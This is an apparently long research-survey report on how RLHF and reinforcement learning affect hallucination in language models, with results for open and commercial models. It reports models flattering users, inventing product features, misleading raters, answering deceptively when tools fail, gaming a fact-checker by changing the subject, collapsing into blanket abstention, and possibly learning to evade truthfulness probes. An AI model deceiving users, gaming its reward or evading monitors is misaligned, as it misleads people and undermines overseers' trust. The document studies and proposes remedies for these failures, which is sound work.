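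Time pressure probably explains part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for most people to read in three minutes, so these evaluators were closer to the rater who doesn't check the citation. Wen and colleagues didn't test how people would do with more time. As a control, they trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, so the problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

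One response is to give raters AI help. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using an AI checker that searched the web. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the AI judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Letting people decide those cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

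Seeing only the AI's evidence helped raters when the AI's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to repeat its mistakes. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy was 82.7% and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues measured only the quality of ratings and didn't train a model on the improved labels to see whether it hallucinated less.

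### Pleasing the customer

Raters can also reward a false answer because it tells them what they hoped to hear. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop where an AI assistant answers questions about products. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth.

The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The test focused on whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted, such as 8K resolution. The assistant's information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or was insufficient to tell.

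When the information was missing, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model also became better at confirming features that existed, from 87.5% to 97.8%, but mainly because it had become more likely to answer yes in all three cases.

To test whether the model had lost track of the facts or stopped reporting them, the team asked it the same questions in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and the model's claim to the customer. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted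 to reporting the truth more than confused about it. If they are right, RLHF can weaken the link between an internal signal and the answer, which abstention training tries to strengthen.

These numbers come from a setting that strongly favours deception, because the shopper would be happiest to find the desired feature at the lowest price. Claims made without evidence became 55.6% more frequent in the shop, but only about 9% more frequent across 2,400 other advice scenarios and 4% on political questions. Another AI model did the labelling and agreed with the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time.

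*RLHS* (2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes having raters judge an answer only after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than ordinary RLHF while keeping satisfaction high. The method suits advice whose consequences are easy to simulate. To expose an invented citation, the simulation would have to include someone looking it up.

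### Lost calibration

Preference training can also make a model's confidence less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. The match was much worse afterwards, though the RLHF model did as well as the base model on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams. In the same report, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, so a model can become more truthful on one test while its probabilities become less reliable on another.

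The formula for the ideal solution shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives one option a 60% probability and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first one point higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the first option to 92%, although it adds no information about which is right. GPT-4's post-training also included other methods, so the report doesn't show how much of the damage came from RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also names instruction tuning and the conversational format as causes, citing evidence that such models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

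Some of the lost calibration is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's early RLHF models was badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Raising the temperature divides the scores that determine the probabilities by a fixed number, which flattens the probabilities. In a choice between two options, it would turn 95% confidence into about 76%. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single adjustment couldn't remove. The adjustment also leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so a wrong top answer stays wrong. It reduces hallucination only if the model, or the system around it, abstains when confidence is low.

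Other researchers have tried to change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. It tested two modified versions of PPO that correct for this bias. Both reduced calibration error and performed about as well as ordinary PPO.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) replaces human preferences with a reward based on the model's own confidence in the words of its answer. The method improved calibration without reducing accuracy on two sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice tests, and it also made poorly calibrated models more accurate. Those tests require little recall of obscure facts, so the method's effect on hallucinations about such facts is still unclear.

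### Agreeable and long answers

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to preference data. In comparisons collected by Anthropic, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes both Sharma's findings and the withdrawal.

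In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Several public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

On those prompts, the team sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they sampled, the more often the one they kept agreed with the user's error. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the model correct the user more often. The reward models therefore scored truthful answers higher in most cases, but a developer who optimises harder will also make the model agree with users' errors more often in the rest.

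Their mathematics also shows where the effect should be largest. If the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability p, the change from training is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user and highest when it agrees about half the time. A user's mistaken suggestion should therefore have the most influence on questions where the model has little firm knowledge, which are also where it is most likely to hallucinate.

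Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise changes the RLHF model as little as possible. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among sampled answers. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes as it does raters' mistakes.

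They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the prompt's mistaken belief. Separate raters might help, but the study didn't test this. Lambert notes that separating the roles is harder in longer conversations, because the person writing the next message has to choose which answer to continue from.

Raters also tend to favour long answers. Wen and colleagues cite a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which learned to write longer answers while their quality fell. Longer answers create more opportunities for hallucination because each added claim could be wrong. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. Lambert considers the bias towards length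 easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy.

Labelling individual claims would deal with long answers more directly. A preference between two whole answers rewards every sentence in the winner, including any false ones. A rater who marks each claim can penalise an invented citation and still reward the useful explanation around it. Lambert says this gives a richer signal but requires more complicated data collection. Wen and colleagues suggest it might hold up better against persuasive errors, but they didn't test it. Marking each claim doesn't help raters recognise which ones are false. The raters in Jain's first experiment judged one sentence at a time and still got about a quarter of them wrong.

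## Rewarding truth and abstention directly

A factuality reward scores answers with an answer key, an automated fact-checker or a probe, so developers don't have to depend on raters to spot false claims. The training algorithm can stay much the same as in RLHF. But developers have to choose the scores for wrong answers and abstentions carefully, because small changes can produce a model that always guesses or one that never answers.

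### How the points set a confidence threshold

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else makes guessing pay, just as it does on most benchmarks.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points, while an abstention still scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%, as in the earlier example of a −3 penalty. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.2 points for answering when c = 1, but −0.6 when c = 3, so it should then abstain. If an abstention itself earns a points, the threshold becomes (c + a)/(1 + c).

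A stricter threshold also reduces the number of right answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. With c = 1, it should answer them all, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. With c = 3, it should abstain on all of them, which avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Abstaining is better only if an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

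### How GRPO uses the points

This arithmetic describes the model that would score best, and training may not find it. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that came out of DeepSeek's work on maths. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and every answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

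Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward for a question, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The advantages depend on the reward as follows.

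| Points for right / abstaining / wrong | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

The 1/0/0 reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so training discourages both equally. If a group contains no right answers, every response in it scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The reward therefore discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes gets right and never encourages it on questions the model can't answer.

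### Training on correctness alone

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how this affects abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using PPO and a 1/0/0 reward. They then tested the models on 600 maths problems with no valid answer, using a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or below.

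In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem said that the integers began with 1. Without that detail there is no unique answer, but a model trained on correctness alone assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded abstention on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. It also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems, but held steady on another maths test. The smallest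 model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training problems.

All the answerable test questions were maths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model still answered ordinary factual questions. Like Abstain-R1, the model learned mainly to recognise defective questions rather than gaps in its own memory.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, link training that rewards only correctness to errors on answerable questions. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. On HaluEval-QA, where the model judges which of two answers is factual, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. They then examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

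This evidence is weaker than Song's before-and-after test. V3 and R1 differ in more than their reward. In four of the six pairs that Li and Ng compared, the reasoning model was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of its own. One of those models scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing should give about 50%. Lost knowledge can't explain a score that low, so some of the errors may come from output in the wrong format.

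Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. With a 1/0 reward and the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model's weights change only when it samples a right answer. If that happens with probability p, the standard deviation of the update is roughly √((1 − p)/p) times its average, or about ten times when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is very noisy. They argue that the model also has to keep its answers varied enough to find the right one by chance, which makes false statements more likely. And if it always gives the same wrong answer, it scores 0 every time and its weights never change. This explains why a confident error would survive training, but not why training would create one.

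Their remedy, FSPO, also scores the reasoning. An automated checker compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and scores it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Training then discourages a contradicted sentence even when the final answer is right. Li and Ng applied this to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. The model's HaluEval-QA score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% and its GSM8K score from 65.2% to 89.5%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval-QA than ordinary GRPO on the same data, so a factuality reward doesn't have to weaken reasoning. FSPO requires a relevant passage for every factual training question.

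### TruthRL and KARL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with the 1/0/−1 reward. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, and had another language model judge the answers. A correctness-only version scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions.

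| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, original model | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| No retrieval, correctness only | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| No retrieval, TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| With retrieval, original model | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| With retrieval, correctness only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| With retrieval, TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Wei and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Among only the questions it didn't answer correctly, TruthRL reduced the share of wrong answers from 74% to 27% without retrieval and from 85% to 45% with it. Without retrieval, nearly all of the improvement came from the model abstaining on questions it used to get wrong. With retrieval, the model also answered more questions correctly, presumably because it got better at using the documents.

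Training reduced right answers more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across CRAG and three datasets it hadn't trained on, all without retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per 100 questions, but its right answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6.

Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, which teaches abstention by imitation. When they tested the two Llama models on GSM8K, the R-Tuning version abstained on 91% of the problems and solved only 2%. The TruthRL version solved 85%, slightly more than the original model's 83%. Both versions had learned to abstain on factual questions, but only the R-Tuning version also began abstaining on maths problems that the model could already solve.

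With retrieval, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 cut wrong answers from 26.9 to 15.8 per 100 questions and increased abstentions from 15.4 to 33.7. A reward of zero gave the best net score. Wei and colleagues also labelled questions in advance as beyond the model's knowledge if it failed them 256 times in a row, and rewarded abstention on those. This made results slightly worse on CRAG, and they suspect that the labels went out of date as the model improved.

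*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates that estimate of the knowledge boundary throughout training. If any answer in the current group is right, it treats the question as answerable and gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a 1/0/0 reward, which encourages the model to try. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and compared KARL with their own run of TruthRL's reward. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

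| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong | Net | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7 / 55.3 | −16.6 | 23.0 / 44.5 | −21.5 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 12.6 | 37.0 / 63.0 | −26.0 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 (TruthRL) | 34.9 / 11.5 | 23.4 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 | 2.1 |

After training with KARL, both models gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Llama also improved on biomedical questions it hadn't trained on, where its wrong answers fell from 43.9 to 9.5 per 100 and its right answers rose from 55.8 to 57.7. Training with TruthRL's reward instead cut Llama's right answers on those questions to 39.0 per 100.

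Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that penalises frequent abstention, but TruthRL's reward gave Qwen a better net score on NaturalQuestions. One reason may be that KARL counts a question as answerable after a single success. If a model gets a question right one time in five, 83% of groups of eight sampled answers will include at least one right answer. In those groups, abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer, even though the model is usually wrong. KARL therefore seems the better choice when unhelpful abstentions do more harm than errors, and TruthRL's simpler reward seems better when errors do more harm.

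### When a model stops answering

KARL has two stages because training with a fixed 1/0/−1 reward can end in constant abstention. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so every abstention in them gets a positive advantage. The model abstains more, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once all the answers in a group are abstentions, they have equal rewards and zero advantage, so the reward no longer changes the model. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, with 64 questions per update, Llama reached 100% abstention early in training and stopped learning.

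The opposite failure is also hard to undo. When Gao and colleagues used the 1/0/0 reward for all of the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage rewarded abstentions, but the model never produced any, so that reward had no effect.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found the same problem with Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on open-ended maths problems. It almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. When they fine-tuned it first, on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it learned to abstain on 39% of the problems, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 35%.

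Equal rewards explain why a model that always abstains continues to do so, but not why the KL penalty fails to make it answer again or why it abstains on questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions.

Let s be the probability that the model answers and v the log-odds of answering, which started at v₀. For a question that the model would get right with probability p, two forces act on v:

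- force from the reward = s(1 − s) × [(1 + c)p − c]
- force from the KL penalty = s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v)

Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. So as the model approaches constant abstention, the pull back toward its starting behaviour weakens at the same rate as the reward's pull.

The same weights affect whether the model answers each question, so training on hard questions also changes whether it answers easy ones. If answering everything would lose points on average, the model can quickly improve its score by becoming less willing to answer anything. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would end up close to the right threshold for answering. This collapse into abstention is easy to miss in the training log because the average reward rises from below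 zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

GRPO can also cancel the intended penalty. When a group contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of c. In a group of eight, a right answer worth 1 point gets an advantage of about +2.65, and a wrong answer worth −3 points gets about −2.65. A developer who set c = 3 to get a 75% threshold would in effect be training for 50%.

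To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't cause a collapse. They then tested the model on 500 separate questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model continued to answer.

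A single run with a 7-billion-weight model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, though not on every question. In theory, collapse need not be permanent, but a developer might have to wait a very long time for the model to recover.

The other studies' results roughly fit this account. In the table below, c is always 1, and the threshold varies with the reward for abstaining. Jha and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The fourth column gives the original model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

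| Model and questions | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Accuracy when answering, before training | Abstained after training | Right answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medical | +0.3 | 65% | 48% | 100% | 45% → 0% |
| Granite 2B, medical | 0 | 50% | 48% | 78% | 45% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 0 | 50% | 34% | 83% | 23% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 0 | 50% | 41% | 54% | 39% → 35% |
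| Qwen3-4B, medical | +0.3 | 65% | 71% | 41% | 65% → 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 0 | 50% | 71% | 16% | 65% → 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with retrieval | 0 | 50% | 53% | 24% | 49% → 57% |

Models lost the largest share of their right answers where their accuracy started below the threshold. A model that is usually wrong should decline more often, but Granite lost every correct answer, which no sensible threshold would require. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold drops to 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. Neither Granite nor Qwen3-4B abstained at all under that reward. The medical tests had only about 100 questions, so small differences between those rows mean little.

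Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence r between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards a model most for reporting its true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers with too low a confidence, and can therefore change c later without retraining.

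The weight α must be greater than 1. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly and reports 0.3 confidence. Without the α term, its expected score is 0.79, but it could get a perfect 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the expected score for the first answer rises to 1.39, while the wrong answer still scores 1.

In three runs with the 1.5B model, this method raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%. The confidence reports also became more accurate. These experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and training mixtures designed to cause a collapse. A separate probe read the confidence from the model's activations, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well with confidence stated in words.

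### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so grading the whole answer as right, wrong or abstained is too crude. Tian and colleagues (2023) and the FLAME project (2024) used automated fact-checkers to decide which of two long answers was more accurate, then trained models on those preferences with DPO. In the Meta project *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead checked each new answer during training.

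Their checker, VeriScore, extracts the factual claims from an answer, searches the web for each one and asks a language model whether the results support it. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three parts reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Precision alone can favour short answers. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6, or 0.833. One with 50 supported and 10 unsupported claims scores 50/61, or 0.820, although it contains far more correct information. Adding the detail term with λ = 0.01 raises the scores to 0.851 for the short answer and 0.859 for the long one, so the long answer ranks higher.

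A model can still score well on both precision and detail by changing the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this by giving a bonus only when a language model judges the new answer better than one from the original model.

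Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was better than the original model's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
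| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version that rewarded precision and detail had the highest share of supported claims but the least popular answers, because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. The paper's headline result, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in hallucination, comes from the version that rewarded only precision and relevance. Hallucination here means the share of unsupported claims, which fell from 55.0% to 31.9%.

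DPO training on the same checker's scores reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The DPO pairs contained no measure of relevance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from checking answers during training.

Speed was the main practical obstacle. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to less than five seconds by running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel. Training used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and less than a day at the new one.

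The team used the original VeriScore to evaluate the model and a different version to train it, which somewhat reduces the risk that the model scores well only because it learned one checker's quirks. But both versions use the same method and may make the same mistakes, and no people checked the final answers.

### Rewards read from the model's activations

Running searches for every claim is expensive, even when it is fast. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire replaced most of these searches with probes on Gemma-3-12B. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. They then trained the probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

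One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another flags those likely to be false. The model must then choose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses that score as its reward.

Goodfire measured its 58% reduction in hallucinations with the whole system running and the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. The reduction has three parts:

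- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the repairs themselves, which fixed or withdrew false claims.

If a developer released the trained weights without the probes, only the 10 points would remain. Without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same monitoring and inserted repairs achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Training also improved the repairs, so it contributes more than 10 points to the full system, but much of the benefit comes from monitoring and correction at run time.

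The 10-point gain doesn't seem to come from saying less. Without repairs in the text, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and its scores on standard benchmarks were similar. But the probe-based system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations and failed to repair 42% of those it caught. Detectors that read a model's activations are worst at catching errors that come from a strong but false association, so the system may be especially likely to miss those.

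Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search, roughly 90 times as much. The estimate excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes.

A model trained against a probe might also learn to produce activations that the probe classifies as truthful. To make this harder, the team ran the reward probes on a copy of the original model whose weights stayed fixed during training. They found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but say that this could change with more training.

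## How far hallucination has fallen in deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far trained open models with a few billion weights. Results for commercial models since 2025 are mixed. Hallucination rose in one generation of OpenAI models, then fell sharply on some tests and only slightly on others.

### The setback of 2025

Hallucination rose with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's system card, a safety report released with the models, compares them with an older reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

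The card doesn't define its "hallucination rate", but the figures look like shares of all questions. If so, the model didn't attempt the remaining questions. The last column assumes this and converts the results to the denominator used elsewhere in this report.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
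| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 abstained on 29 fewer than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said the cause needed more research. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge. That explains why o4-mini gave fewer right answers, but not why it gave so many wrong ones instead of abstaining.

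Rewarding only correct answers would produce this pattern, because it discourages models from abstaining, but OpenAI hasn't published the reward it used. OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning on reasoning, so that method alone can't explain why o3 guessed more than o1.

### What improved with GPT-5

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed reducing hallucinations as a training goal. The company tested the new models with web search on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and had another language model check their claims. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares each GPT-5 model with the one it replaced.

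| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main (its successor) | o3 | gpt-5-thinking (its successor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking averaged about 0.3 wrong claims per response, compared with 1.1 for o3, while making only 6% fewer correct claims than o3. The faster gpt-5-main improved less, and its responses contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's, so some of its improvement probably came from saying less. The automated checker agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the checker tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did.

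Better search can't explain all of the improvement, because gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on two public sets of questions that call for long factual answers, with or without web access. The gain was smaller on SimpleQA without web access, where gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of all questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3, and its accuracy was only one percentage point higher. OpenAI says it focused especially on open-ended factual prompts, and the model improved most on those.

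According to the card, OpenAI also gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it couldn't complete, such as ones with a broken tool or a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting this. In later tests, it answered deceptively 11% of the time when browsing tools failed, compared with 61% for o3, and 9% of the time when images were missing, compared with 87% for o3. Those tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a more varied set of unanswerable questions, the model rightly abstained on only 53%, compared with 44% for o3. Abstention training in small models also transferred unevenly to new topics.

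OpenAI's later figures don't form a continuous series. According to Aigazine, a news site, the company's GPT-5.2 system card reports that 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If those figures are right, GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 Thinking. The 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking is also about a quarter of its original 4.5%, so OpenAI had probably changed the test.

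In 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (Engadget, *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*). It later said that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*). The two reductions can't be multiplied together, because the first counts claims and the second counts responses.

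OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. The test is useful for checking whether known mistakes recur. But if some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the selection favours Astra, because even a model that was equally error-prone overall would probably get some of those questions right.

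OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". That benchmark seems to cover false claims about the model's own abilities, such as which tools it can use, rather than facts about the world.

### The range on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience gives a better comparison between companies, because one outside firm puts the same questions to every model without tools. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort in first place, with a net score of 67. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.)

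The two figures come from different versions of the test and can't be compared directly. Version 1.1 removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores. Progress since 2025 is therefore real, but its exact size is unknown. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain the progress, because the average net score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

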